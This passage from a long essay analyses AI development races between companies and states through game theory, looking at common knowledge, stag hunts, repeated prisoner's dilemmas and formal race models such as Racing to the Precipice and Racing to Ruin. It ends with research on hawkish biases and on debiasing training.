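| | Harvard Gazette | Association for Psychological Science |
|---|---|---|
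| Private knowledge | about 15% | about 10% |
| Shared knowledge | about 50% | just under half |
| Common knowledge | 85% | about 90% |

Common knowledge of the payoffs doesn't determine which equilibrium the players of a stag hunt will choose, so game theory didn't guarantee that the loudspeaker announcement would lead to cooperation. Most participants still took public news that cooperation would pay as a cue to cooperate, which is the best evidence for the awareness claim's last premise. However, nobody in the market had reason to doubt the announced price, the stakes were small, and the players had no conflict of interest once the price was high.

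People also tend to think they have common knowledge when they don't. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) asked participants to read stories about two people who learn of the same event, such as a car crash. When the two had watched the crash together, 63% of participants agreed that the pair could be credited with beliefs about each other's beliefs to any depth. But 23% agreed even when one of the two had learned of the crash without the other's knowledge, which gave them no basis for agreeing.

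Bolander and colleagues found that this tendency can lead to large penalties. In their game, two coworkers arrive at work ten minutes apart, and each knows only her own arrival time. They want to have coffee together in the canteen, but only if both arrive before 9:00. If one goes to the canteen and the other goes to her office, both are penalized, by up to 921 times the smallest penalty. Someone who arrives at 8:50 should go to her office, because her coworker may be arriving at 9:00. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that they both have time, but her coworker may be arriving at 8:50 and going to the office, so she should go to her office too. The same reasoning applies at 8:30, 8:20 and 8:10. In Aumann's terms, a chain of situations that somebody can't rule out leads from every arrival time to 9:00, so it is never common knowledge that both are early.

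The 802 participants, including students on two university AI courses, had great difficulty accepting this. They tried to meet in the canteen even when they had only the shallowest shared knowledge, and kept trying after heavy penalties.

More encouragingly, *Identifying the reasons for coordination failure in a laboratory experiment* (Külpmann and Khantadze, 2016) reports that about 76% of participants chose the action that led to the best joint outcome, although they had no common knowledge. People's willingness to overlook missing levels of knowledge can therefore help them coordinate, but it can also lead one company to stop racing because it takes for granted that the others are about to stop.

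Public announcements spare people from guessing what others know. In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe explains ceremonies, rallies and some advertising as ways to create common knowledge. A new computer standard, for example, is worth buying only if others buy it. An advertisement during a popular broadcast lets each viewer know that many others are watching. Chwe therefore expects sellers of such products to pay more per viewer for popular programmes. On the podcast Social Science Bites, Pinker uses the same idea to explain why autocrats fear public criticism. No regime can intimidate every citizen at once, so it must keep them from learning together that they all despise it.

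In a technology race, it matters what becomes common knowledge. An open letter, such as the one that employees of AI companies signed in 2026, can make it common knowledge that the signatories are worried. It doesn't make the danger common knowledge among readers who weigh the evidence differently, because common knowledge, on Lewis's account, requires shared standards of reasoning. Common knowledge of the danger is also different from common knowledge that the companies will stop. In Lewis's theory, people who follow a convention have common knowledge of both the game and their intentions.

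### How sure each racer has to be

In the stag hunt with r = 3/2, the threshold of 2/3 applies to a player's belief about what the rival will do, whatever the rival's reasons. Causal decision theorists need that belief as much as anyone. The 2/3 that came up for superrational players at r = 3/4 was instead the probability that two players make the same choice. A company could reach the stag hunt threshold by reading a rival's budget, without asking whether the two of them think alike.

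With more racers, a player has to be more than 2/3 confident that all the others will restrain, since one racer is enough to cause the whole damage. If there are five racers and they choose independently, each of the other four must restrain with a probability above about 0.90, because 0.90 multiplied by itself four times is about 2/3. With ten racers it is about 0.96. These requirements fall as the danger grows:

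| Number of racers | r = 3/2 | r = 3 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Five | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Ten | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

Learning that a technology is more dangerous than they thought helps players in a stag hunt, even if they learn nothing about one another, because they can then cooperate with less confidence in their rivals.

The market experiments give some sense of whether common knowledge could supply the rest. At r = 3/2, the two-player threshold of 0.67 falls between the share of participants who cooperated with shared knowledge and the share who did so with common knowledge. But if five racers each had an 85% chance of restraint, the chance that a given racer's four rivals would all restrain would be only 52%. At r = 3 that would be plenty, and at r = 3/2 it would not. (Companies are not bakers, so none of this is a forecast.)

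Assuming that racers choose independently may understate the probability that all of them show restraint, which is the probability that matters. If they all respond to the same event, such as the signing of a treaty on live television, their choices may be correlated. The probability that all of them show restraint can then be above 2/3 even if each racer is less than 96% reliable. But a single event could also lead them all to race.

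### The prisoner's dilemma, once and many times

If r is 3/4 and damage adds up, none of this helps in a single round, because racing is dominant. Common knowledge that both are rational only lets each predict that the other will race too.

Repetition could change this, because a player who races in one round may suffer for it in a later one, but not if both players know how many rounds there will be. Suppose two companies play the same game with each new generation of AI, and they know there will be exactly ten generations. In the tenth round, there are no later rounds to consider, so they both race. In the ninth, each knows that the other will race in the tenth whatever happens now, so it has nothing to gain from restraint and races. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round, and so on back to the first. This way of reasoning from the end is called backward induction.

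The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave the example of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times and who each need the other's help with the harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help once her neighbour's corn is harvested, so she doesn't help him, and they both lose part of their crop.

Players need to know more in longer games. Hume's farmer only has to know that her neighbour is rational and knows the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also works through a game with four moves, in which the first player must know that the second knows he is rational, and that she knows he knows she is rational. Common knowledge of rationality includes all these levels, so it removes the players' reasons to cooperate in the repeated dilemma.

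A little doubt about a rival's motives can restore cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma that is repeated a known number of times. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982), by the economists Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, supposes that one player may, with some small probability, be committed to tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the rival's last move. It is worth cooperating with such a player until near the end. A rational player therefore has reason to act as if she were committed, because her rival will keep cooperating as long as he thinks she might be. The paper proves that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit. This limit depends on how strong the doubt is but not on how long the game lasts, so in a long enough game the players cooperate most of the time.

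A small doubt is enough with the race payoffs. Suppose you think your rival has a 1% chance of playing tit for tat and will otherwise race in every round. You can try restraint and switch to racing for good as soon as the rival races. If the rival always races, you end up 1/4 worse off, once. If it plays tit for tat, you avoid a long series of rounds at −1/2 each. Trying restraint has a higher expected payoff than constant racing if the game has over 51 rounds.

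Teaching everyone game theory could therefore make races harder to end. If the lessons made it common knowledge that every player always chooses the best reply, they would remove the doubt that made cooperation possible. Players would be safer if they suspected that the others might act on principle instead.

Players who don't know which round will be the last can't reason backwards from it. Suppose each company restrains until the other races and then races forever. Whether this threat deters racing depends on the discount factor d, the value of a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. It is lower if the players are impatient or the game may end before the next round. At r = 3/4, a company that races gains 1/4 now and loses 1/2 in every later round, and those losses are worth (1/2) × d/(1 − d) today. They equal or exceed the gain if d is at least 1/3.

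For other values of r in the dilemma's range, the requirement is (1 − r)/r. It is about 0.82 at r = 0.55 and 0.11 at r = 0.9, so the threat works best where racing does the most harm. The threat also works better when the rival notices racing quickly. If it goes unnoticed for five rounds, the requirement at r = 3/4 rises from 0.33 to 0.80.

Meeting the one-third condition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing forever is still an equilibrium. A company choosing between racing forever and restraining under the threat is in something like a stag hunt. With d = 1/2, it needs to be more than 50% confident that its rival has chosen conditional restraint for restraint to be the better choice. With d = 0.9, it needs only about 6%. Common knowledge is useful again here, because both companies can learn from a public agreement which equilibrium to expect.

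But a race for a decisive technology may not give the loser another round. If a company that races alone has an even chance of getting permanently out of its rival's reach, the rival can retaliate only half the time, so d must be at least 1/2 even before counting the prize for winning. If racing alone for one round always wins, no amount of patience will help. Models with continuous progress and monitoring can represent this better than a game with separate rounds. The threat to race forever may also lack credibility, since after one lapse both companies would rather forgive and start again, and a company that expects forgiveness has less to fear.

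### Common knowledge instead of regulation

In 2023 the writer Karl von Wendt proposed that common knowledge might stop people from building uncontrollable AI even if regulation could not. He argues that most drivers would stop at red lights even without the threat of a fine, because they expect other drivers to follow the same rules. If the leaders of the top AI companies all understood that the race was likely to end in disaster, and knew that the others understood it too, they could agree to abandon it. He thinks the belief that artificial general intelligence is inevitable could be a deadly self-fulfilling prophecy.

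Von Wendt's examples come from different games. We don't need common knowledge to keep us from climbing into a tiger's cage or eating unknown mushrooms, because restraint is the best choice there whatever others do, as it is with Grace's sand. Traffic rules, languages and money are better examples, because each person benefits from adopting them if others do too. Von Wendt also mentions two failures, climate change and the refusal of many people to get vaccinated or wear masks during the covid pandemic. Climate change is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, since each country gets most of the benefit of the others' efforts whether or not it acts itself. He notes that common knowledge about the climate hasn't stopped many governments and companies from ignoring it.

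The research he relies on supports the same conclusion. *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes altruistic cooperation, in which people give something up to help others, from mutualistic cooperation, in which everyone involved benefits at once. It studies coordination, which is mutualistic. A company that stops racing in a prisoner's dilemma gives something up for its rival's benefit, and the market experiments did not test whether a loudspeaker announcement would persuade anyone to do that.

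The proposal could work if the AI race is a stag hunt. Von Wendt thinks it makes no difference who builds the AI that destroys the world, and he calls it a fallacy to want to build it first. If disaster is certain, he is right, because the winner gains nothing and racing is pointless even when rivals race. But a leader who sees a fair chance of survival could still gain by winning, so she has a reason to race if she expects others to. His case therefore depends on leaders agreeing that disaster is close to certain, which requires much more than common knowledge that AI is dangerous. He reports that the leaders of several AI companies had publicly acknowledged some of the risk while the race continued at full speed.

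He also accepts that there must be nobody who both can and wants to build uncontrollable AI. Common knowledge can reduce the number of people who want to, but he doesn't expect it to reach everyone, and he would use regulation, such as tracking advanced chips, to reduce the number who can. He had hoped to do without regulation, but it would make common knowledge much more likely to work. In the stag hunt with r = 3/2, cutting the number of racers from ten to two would lower the reliability that each needs from the others from 0.96 to 0.67.

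## Models of races between rivals who know each other to be rational

In the games so far, a player either races or holds back, and the danger of racing is fixed. In real races, players can also cut corners on safety and fall behind or pull ahead, and the danger can grow as the technology improves. Several formal models include these features. Their players know how dangerous the race is and respond rationally to one another, so they already know most of what racers would learn under the awareness claim.

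### What racers know about who is ahead

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. The probability that this AI works is the team's safety level, and if it doesn't work, there is a disaster.

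A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum µ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is close to 0, skimping on safety is almost the only way to win, and the teams take no precautions.

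The danger also depends on what the teams know about capabilities. For µ = 2, the paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1/2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When e = 1 and the two teams know nothing, each expects to win half the time. Cutting safety would make a team slightly more likely to win, but it would also make its AI more dangerous in the half of cases it would have won anyway. At µ = 2, the added danger outweighs the better chance of winning.

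If each team knows its own capability, a weak team has a reason to take risks, because it rarely wins and so rarely suffers from its low safety. In equilibrium, a team's safety level is half its capability, and disasters happen when both teams are weak.

If both capabilities are public, the stronger team has to worry about being overtaken. Suppose its lead is 0.3. If it chose a safety level of 0.8, its rival could win with a safety level just under 0.5, and would rather do that than lose. The leader is secure only if it reduces its safety level to 0.3, because the rival would then have to abandon safety altogether to catch up. The danger is therefore greatest when two teams know they are evenly matched.

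Armstrong and colleagues call this "the curse of too much information". Complete ignorance is always safest in their model, but public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. With two teams, µ = 1/2 and e = 1/2, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both capabilities are public. In 2013 they thought that AI research was close to complete ignorance, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be. That is harder to believe now that companies can test each other's released models.

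Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between states to use a dangerous military technology. They find that information about rivals can reduce competition, if states discover that they are far apart, or make it fiercer, if they discover that they are close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes a bigger difference to the chance of victory. In *Racing to the Precipice* even the smallest lead guarantees victory, so its numbers may be too pessimistic for races in which coming a close second is still worth something.

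These results are a reason to doubt that every kind of openness makes a race safer. They are not an argument against teaching people about the danger, since every team in both models already understands it.

### Two countries that can accelerate

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, models a simpler choice between two countries. Each can develop AGI at a baseline pace, or accelerate by diverting resources from reducing risk. One of them always gets AGI first, which is worth A to that country and B to the other. They are equally likely to be first if they choose the same pace, but a country at the baseline pace has only a chance x, below 1/2, of beating one that accelerates. If either accelerates, both lose c.

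Suppose A = 10, B = 2 and x = 1/4. Coming first is then worth 8 more than coming second. Accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first by 1/4 whatever the other country does, so its expected gain from accelerating is 2. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if c is less than 2 and in a stag hunt if c is more than 2.

A second racer adds no damage, as in Conitzer's story about the candles, but here the countries compete for one prize. If both accelerate, their chances of winning it are equal again and they have lost c without gaining anything, so joint acceleration is a trap however small c is.

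A country that expects its rival to accelerate will accelerate too, however large c is, so learning about the danger can at most turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The baseline pace is then the better choice if the probability that the rival will choose it is above 2/c, which is 67% at c = 3 and 20% at c = 10.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until there are coordination mechanisms based on common knowledge of the global risks. Their model does not support the awareness claim, however, because its countries have the same information and the same view of the risks from the start, and still end up in a prisoner's dilemma if the prize is large enough. The model does support their narrower conclusion that shared recognition that the danger exceeds the prize makes cooperation possible, and that each country then needs a way to verify what the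 other is doing.

They also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Restraint is easier to sustain if steady progress brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. So if the prize outweighs the danger, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

### Why the race stops, and why it stops late

Unlike these models, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, lets a player stop partway and see whether its rival follows. Two AI chief executives had said they would prefer to slow down if the others did, and the paper examines why such a slowdown is hard to arrange.

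In one model, two firms improve their technology at the same steady speed until they stop, and a firm that has stopped can't start again. Each firm's profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. As long as either firm is still developing, a disaster may permanently reduce both firms' profits to zero. The risk of disaster at any moment, called the hazard, depends only on how advanced the leading firm's technology is. Once both firms stop, the danger is over and they go on earning from what they have built.

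Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5 a year (its own gain), and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate of 0.25 a year (the erosion). The hazard starts low and rises as the technology advances.

If a firm's rival has already stopped, continuing increases the firm's future profits at a rate of 0.5, but the firm also risks losing them all at a rate equal to the hazard. It will therefore continue until the hazard reaches 0.5 and then stop. We call this point the cap.

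Suppose both firms reach the cap together. Each knows that if it stops, the other will see this, find itself racing alone, and stop too. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping, and neither goes any further. This argument needs perfect monitoring, because the rival has to see the stop immediately, and common knowledge of rationality, because each firm relies on the other to respond rationally. This is another case of backward induction, but here it helps the players stop.

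Before the cap, the same knowledge prevents restraint. Each firm knows that its rival would rather keep going, so a firm that stopped early would fall behind without ending the danger. Yet both would be better off stopping earlier. When they race side by side, each firm's progress partly cancels the other's, and their profits grow at a rate of only 0.25. If they could commit to stopping together, they would stop when the hazard reached 0.25.

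The difference can be large. If the hazard doubles every year, the chance of disaster while it rises from 0.25 to 0.5 is about 30%. Both firms keep racing through that year even though each knows the risk and knows that the other knows it.

With other profit functions, one firm may stop before the other, and the race may end before the cap. But the race always continues at least to the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never advanced.

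### How quickly a firm notices that its rival has stopped

Fudenberg and Koh then weaken the monitoring, so that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. The detection rate is 1 divided by the average delay, so a rate of 2 a year means an average delay of six months.

Their worked example uses the same own gain and erosion, with a constant hazard of 1 a year, so that disaster takes a year to arrive on average. This is already above the own gain of 0.5, so firms with perfect monitoring would stop at once. The firms discount future profits at a rate of 0.1 a year. (The paper calls this rate r, but it has nothing to do with the r in Conitzer's game.) If a firm's current profit is 1 a year, the future is worth:

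- **1.18 if both race forever.** The discount rate and the hazard reduce the value of future profits at a combined rate of 1.1, and growth offsets 0.25 of this, which gives 1/0.85.
- **0.74 if the firm stops and its rival never does.** Its profit now shrinks at a rate of 0.25 and the hazard remains, which gives 1/1.35.
- **10 if both stop.** Only the discount rate is left, which gives 1/0.1.

A firm that stops first is betting that its rival will notice before disaster strikes. This bet is better than racing forever if the detection rate is above 1/15 per year, meaning an average delay of less than 15 years. In that case, the firms stop in every equilibrium. Below that rate, stopping together is still an equilibrium, but so is racing forever, which is certain to end in disaster.

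At the threshold delay of fifteen years, the rival has only one chance in 16 of noticing before disaster, which takes one year on average. Stopping first is still as good as racing, because a joint stop is worth far more than any other outcome available to the firms.

Even with better monitoring, each firm would like the other to stop first, since the second to stop ends up with better technology. With an average monitoring delay of one year, stopping first is worth 4.7 and stopping second is worth 6.9, so both firms may hold out for a while. With a delay of one month, the values are 9.1 and 9.6, so a firm gains little by holding out. In general, when monitoring is fast, the expected distance that the firms race past the cap is at most roughly proportional to the average delay.

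### How much trust stopping requires

Up to this point, each firm has been certain that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh finally suppose that each firm might instead be a "crazy type" that never stops. Trust is the probability a firm gives to its rival being rational. If the average delay is two years and the other numbers stay the same, there are three zones:

- **Low trust, below about 9%.** Every equilibrium ends in disaster. Neither firm stops, even if both are in fact rational.
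- **Medium trust, from about 9% to 17%.** Rational firms may stop together at once or race forever, and both are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Neither firm is willing to stop first.
- **High trust, above about 17%.** Stopping first is better than racing forever, so there is no equilibrium in which rational firms are sure to race forever. If trust is 50%, two rational firms have at most a 4% chance of never stopping.

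These thresholds are low because a joint stop is worth more than eight times as much as racing forever. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the medium zone disappears and every equilibrium ends in disaster unless trust is above 38%. As in the simple stag hunt, firms need less trust when the technology is more dangerous.

At some levels of trust, faster monitoring does not help. Suppose trust is just over 8%, so that the rival is 11 times as likely to be crazy as rational. A firm that stops when its rival is crazy ends up 0.44 worse off than if it had kept racing, so stopping is worthwhile only if it gains the firm at least 4.8 when the rival is rational.

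There are two ways to get that gain. If both firms are supposed to stop on the same day, each can either stop as planned or keep racing until it sees that the other has stopped. Waiting for confirmation is costly when news is slow, because the danger continues in the meantime. If nobody is going to stop on a set day, a firm can instead stop first and hope that its rival notices. The table shows what a firm gains in each case if its rival is rational:

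| Average delay | Stopping as planned, compared with waiting for confirmation | Stopping first, compared with racing forever | Result at 8% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 5.9 | 1.0 | Stopping together is an equilibrium |
| 1 year | 3.1 | 3.5 | Nobody stops |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 5.1 | Stopping first is worthwhile |

With a delay of four years, waiting for confirmation is so dangerous that a rational firm would rather stop as planned. With a delay of one year, both firms prefer to wait for confirmation, so neither stops. With a delay of six months, confirmation comes soon enough to make stopping first worth the risk. The joint stop is no longer an equilibrium when the delay is below about 2.3 years, and firms become willing to stop first when it is below about seven months.

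Monitoring can't fully replace trust. Even if firms could instantly see each other stop, every equilibrium would end in disaster if trust were below about 5%.

This result is consistent with the one about the repeated prisoner's dilemma because the two involve different doubts. There, cooperation became possible because of a small doubt about whether the rival might cooperate on principle. Here, the doubt is about whether the rival might race regardless. Common knowledge of rationality removes both doubts, so it hurts players who would otherwise have thought their rival might cooperate and helps those who fear a rival that would race no matter what.

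### Keeping pace with safety

Restraint can be less extreme than a permanent stop. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms choose any speed up to a maximum and change it at any time. A safety threshold advances at a steady speed as researchers learn to control the technology and institutions prepare for it. The firms are in danger only while the more advanced one is beyond this threshold. Pausing doesn't remove the danger immediately, because a technology already beyond the threshold remains dangerous until the threshold catches up.

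The paper compares racing, in which a firm always develops at full speed, with pacing. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind catches up, and a firm that is ahead decides whether to wait for its rival. Once they are level with each other and with the threshold, both advance exactly as fast as safety does.

To get some numbers, keep the own gain of 0.5 and the erosion of 0.25, and let the discount rate be 0.3, the speed of safety half the firms' maximum, and the hazard constant beyond the threshold. The paper's formulas then put the boundaries between its three regions at hazards of 0.125 and 0.25 a year. If both firms start level with the threshold, the two strategies are worth:

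| Hazard beyond the threshold | Both race forever | Both pace forever | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 5.7 | Racing |
| 0.2 | 4.0 | 5.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 5.7 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.1, the firms earn more by racing, so they aren't in a trap, although everyone else may be. At 0.2, they are in something like a stag hunt, since both prefer pacing but neither wants to slow down if its rival will always race. At 0.3, a firm in the lead does better if it slows to the speed of safety for a while, even when its rival never slows down. This is because only the leader's technology creates danger, and avoiding that danger is worth more to the leader than the part of its lead it gives up.

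Faster progress in safety, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing. But pacing has to begin early enough, because if the technology is already far beyond the safety threshold, safety would take so long to catch up that the leader races forever, even under the pacing strategy. Two firms that learn of the danger late may therefore not slow down, even if both understand it perfectly.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm's new model stays hidden for a fixed time before the firm deploys it. A firm can then race in secret for that long, and its rival discovers this too late to close the gap. In the example above, pacing is an equilibrium only if the hidden period is no longer than:

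- about 3 months at a hazard of 0.13
- about 14 months at a hazard of 0.15
- about 4.5 years at a hazard of 0.2

Pacing is impossible when the hazard is below 0.125, and possible above 0.25 however long the firms hide their models. Secrecy therefore matters most when the danger is just great enough for the firms to want restraint. The paper suggests that outside evaluators who track internal progress could shorten the hidden period. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at any hazard and with any hidden period, though this result uses a weaker definition of equilibrium that doesn't require the firms' threats to be credible.

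I think the result understates the problem in one respect. In this version of the model, a hidden technology creates neither profit nor danger until the firm deploys it. If the technology could cause a disaster while it was still secret, secret racing would be dangerous from the start.

### What happens when the assumptions fail

Most of these models have two players with identical payoffs. The argument for the cap also works for more than two firms if monitoring is perfect, because each firm that stops knows that the rest will see it and stop too. Trust is a bigger problem, because a firm has to trust all its rivals at once, as in the stag hunt with many racers. In the example with a two-year delay, 50% trust in a single rival is well inside the high zone. With four such rivals, the chance that all of them are rational is 6%, which is in the low zone. This comparison is rough, because a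 model with five firms would have different payoffs.

Unequal rivals also behave differently from equal ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is moderately hostile or not very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard gives up one kind of technology in return. When the rewards for being ahead are high, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is moderate. An agreement may therefore be easier to reach at some stages of a race than at others, even if nobody learns anything new about the danger.

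The models also assume that the players agree about the hazard. In *Racing to Ruin*, neither firm knows when disaster will strike, but both know exactly how likely it is at each level of technology. A firm that puts the hazard at 0.4, below its own gain of 0.5, keeps racing even after it sees a more worried rival stop. It is rational, but its rival can't tell it apart from a crazy type and has just as much reason to fear it. To trust a rival, a firm must therefore also be confident that the rival sees the same danger. Evidence that convinces both firms could help a great deal, which counts in favour of the awareness claim.

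The model also assumes that stopping ends the danger. If the hazard remains after both firms stop, each firm compares its own gain with how fast the hazard is growing rather than how high it is. The hazard in the worked example is high but constant, so stopping would no longer protect the firms and they would race forever. Fudenberg and Koh point out that a uniformly higher hazard would then prolong a race, because the firms would have less left to lose. They also expect the result to change if firms can restart after stopping, since threats to resume the race could keep it going past the cap but could also help the firms stop earlier.

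Finally, both of their papers assume that the firms care only about their profits and that a disaster ends those profits for both. Executives who also cared about the harm to themselves or to everyone else would stop earlier. But some disasters might harm other people and leave the firms in business, and the firms would then race for longer. If half of all disasters left both firms' profits untouched, in the case where the hazard doubles every year, the firms would count only half the hazard and race for another year, until the hazard reached 1 instead of 0.5. The chance of a disaster during that extra year is about 51%.

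## Whether training and reasoning ability produce cooperation

The players in all these models calculate correctly, but real executives and officials often don't. The first two premises of the awareness claim are that races come from ignorance or bias, and that teaching can correct this among decision-makers. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of both premises, mostly on students and recently on AI models.

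Studies of training and reasoning ability measure different things. Training may lead a player to make fewer errors, to earn more for itself, or to cooperate more, and none of these guarantees the others. In the earlier case, two companies hold back only because they believe r is 3/2 when it is really 3/4. A course could correct this error. If only one company takes the course, it starts racing and raises its own payoff from 0 to 1/4. If both take it, they both race, and each gets −1/2.

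### Biases that favour hawks

The best case that biases worsen rivalry is *Hawkish Biases* (2009), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon. They reviewed seven well-known biases and found that nearly all favour hawkish decisions, meaning more suspicion and aggression in a conflict and less trust when the two sides try to settle it. In their example, a leader hears advice from a hawk and a dove, and the biases make the hawk's arguments more persuasive than they deserve to be.

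Overconfidence is the simplest of these. In one survey they cite, 94% of university professors considered themselves better teachers than the average at their institution. In another, people who had started small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80% or more, when the actual chance was about one in three. In a third study, on overconfidence and aggression, participants ranked themselves against the other players and then ran fictional countries through six rounds of a wargame. They were generally too optimistic, and those who attacked without provocation were especially overconfident, though this result was statistically significant only for men.

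Overconfidence can start a race that neither side would otherwise enter. Suppose the winner of a race gains 10, and each side that races loses 6, including the expected damage. Two equal rivals who know they are equal each expect a net loss of 1 from racing, so they stay out. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each expects a net gain of 2, and they race. As Kahneman and Renshon point out, wars generally happen when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100%.

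The fundamental attribution error is the tendency to explain other people's behavior by their character and neglect their situation. In one experiment, participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. Even when they knew the writers had been assigned a side, they guessed that the writers mostly believed what they wrote. But when we already distrust people, we attribute only their hostile acts to character and explain their friendly acts by circumstances, so a rival's concessions don't improve its reputation.

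This bias matters most in a stag hunt. With r = 3/2, and a second racer that adds no damage, a company should hold back only if its rival is more than 2/3 likely to do the same. If the true probability is 75% but a suspicious company estimates it at 60%, the company races and joint restraint becomes impossible. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same suspicion makes no difference, because the company would have raced anyway.

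People also overestimate how well others can read their intentions. When American forces advanced towards the Chinese border during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson thought China could not possibly doubt that their intentions towards it were peaceful, but China sent almost 800,000 troops to fight them. A company that slows down might make a similar mistake if it assumes its rivals can tell that it has slowed down and so sees no need to let anyone check.

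Other biases make agreements harder to reach. People feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. In one experiment, participants who had just received a coffee mug valued it at $7.12 on average, while participants who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.50. Two countries that each give up 10% of their weapons may therefore both feel cheated, because each gives more weight to the weapons it loses than to those its rival gives up. People also think less of a proposal if it comes from an adversary.

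A subtler bias is pseudo-certainty, in which people focus on what would happen at a later stage and forget that they may never reach it. After the war of 1967, Israel held the Sinai Peninsula, which would certainly have been valuable in another war with Egypt. Israeli hawks therefore opposed returning it. Kahneman and Renshon think the hawks neglected how returning it would affect the chance of another war. Decades of peace suggest that the hawks were wrong. Countries can make the same mistake in a technology race. A country may need the technology if its rival has it, but whether the rival builds it depends partly on what the country does first.

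It is uncertain how much of this applies to real races. The evidence for these biases comes mostly from experiments unrelated to conflict, and Kahneman and Renshon offer them as hypotheses for historians to check, because nobody can prove that a bias caused a particular decision. They also concede that suspicion is sometimes correct, as it was about Hitler. The same bias may also help in one setting and hurt in another. Loss aversion makes concessions painful, but Torges expects it to help rivals reach an agreement, because a catastrophe is also a loss. Training that removed every bias could therefore make cooperation easier in some ways and harder in others.

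### Training people to make fewer errors

Telling people about a bias may do very little to correct it. Kahneman and Renshon report that students who had learned about the attribution error kept making it. Thinking harder didn't help either. In another experiment, people who spent several minutes imagining the motives and strategies of the other players in a computer game became more suspicious of them. In other research on rumination, people who thought for longer also became more confident in their mistaken judgements.

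Practice with feedback works better. Morewedge and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, ran two experiments in which people either watched a training video or played a computer game once. The first had 243 adult participants, according to the blog Isegoria, and a research agency of the US intelligence services sponsored the programme. It covered the attribution error, confirmation bias (the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes) and the bias blind spot (the tendency to see biases in others and miss them in oneself). The second experiment covered three other biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant starting number influences an estimate. Medical Xpress (2016) gives these reductions in bias:

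| | Immediately | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, game | 46% | 35% |
| First experiment, video | 19% | 20% |
| Second experiment, game | 32% | 24% |
| Second experiment, video | 25% | 19% |

These are large effects for a single session. But participants knew they were in a study of biases, and the tests resembled the training, so they had reminders to apply it that company executives don't get before a board meeting.

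Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, tested whether the training carries over to a setting without reminders. They offered the game from the first experiment to graduate business students at HEC Paris. The player is an amateur detective who searches for a missing neighbour and makes judgements that invite bias. After each of three episodes, experts explain the biases, and the player learns how biased each of her decisions was and does practice problems. For example, she learns to test whether honey improved a cake by baking it again without honey and changing nothing else.

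In one of their regular courses, the students also solved a business case with no stated link to the game. Each student led a car-racing team and had to decide whether to start a race on a cold day, with no rival to reason about. Withdrawing would certainly cost money, but an engine failure would cost more. The students had two graphs with different scales, one for races with engine failures and one for races without. The first graph alone showed no clear connection between failures and temperature, but comparing the two showed that the engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

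Of the 108 students who hadn't yet had the training, 72.2% chose to start the race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. The original abstract of *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* described this as a 29% reduction, but the abstract now on the journal's website gives 19%, which matches these percentages. The effect seemed to last. Of the students trained 11 days before the case, 56.8% started the race, compared with 63.2% of those trained 43 to 52 days before, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

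The students chose their own training dates, so this was not a randomised experiment. Better decision makers might have signed up earlier, and trained students did score slightly higher on a test of whether people stop to check intuitive answers. To address this, Sellier and colleagues compared only the 94 students who played the game within three days before or after the case. These students should differ less from one another, so a gap caused by sign-up timing should have shrunk, but it was larger, at 48.0% against 72.7%.

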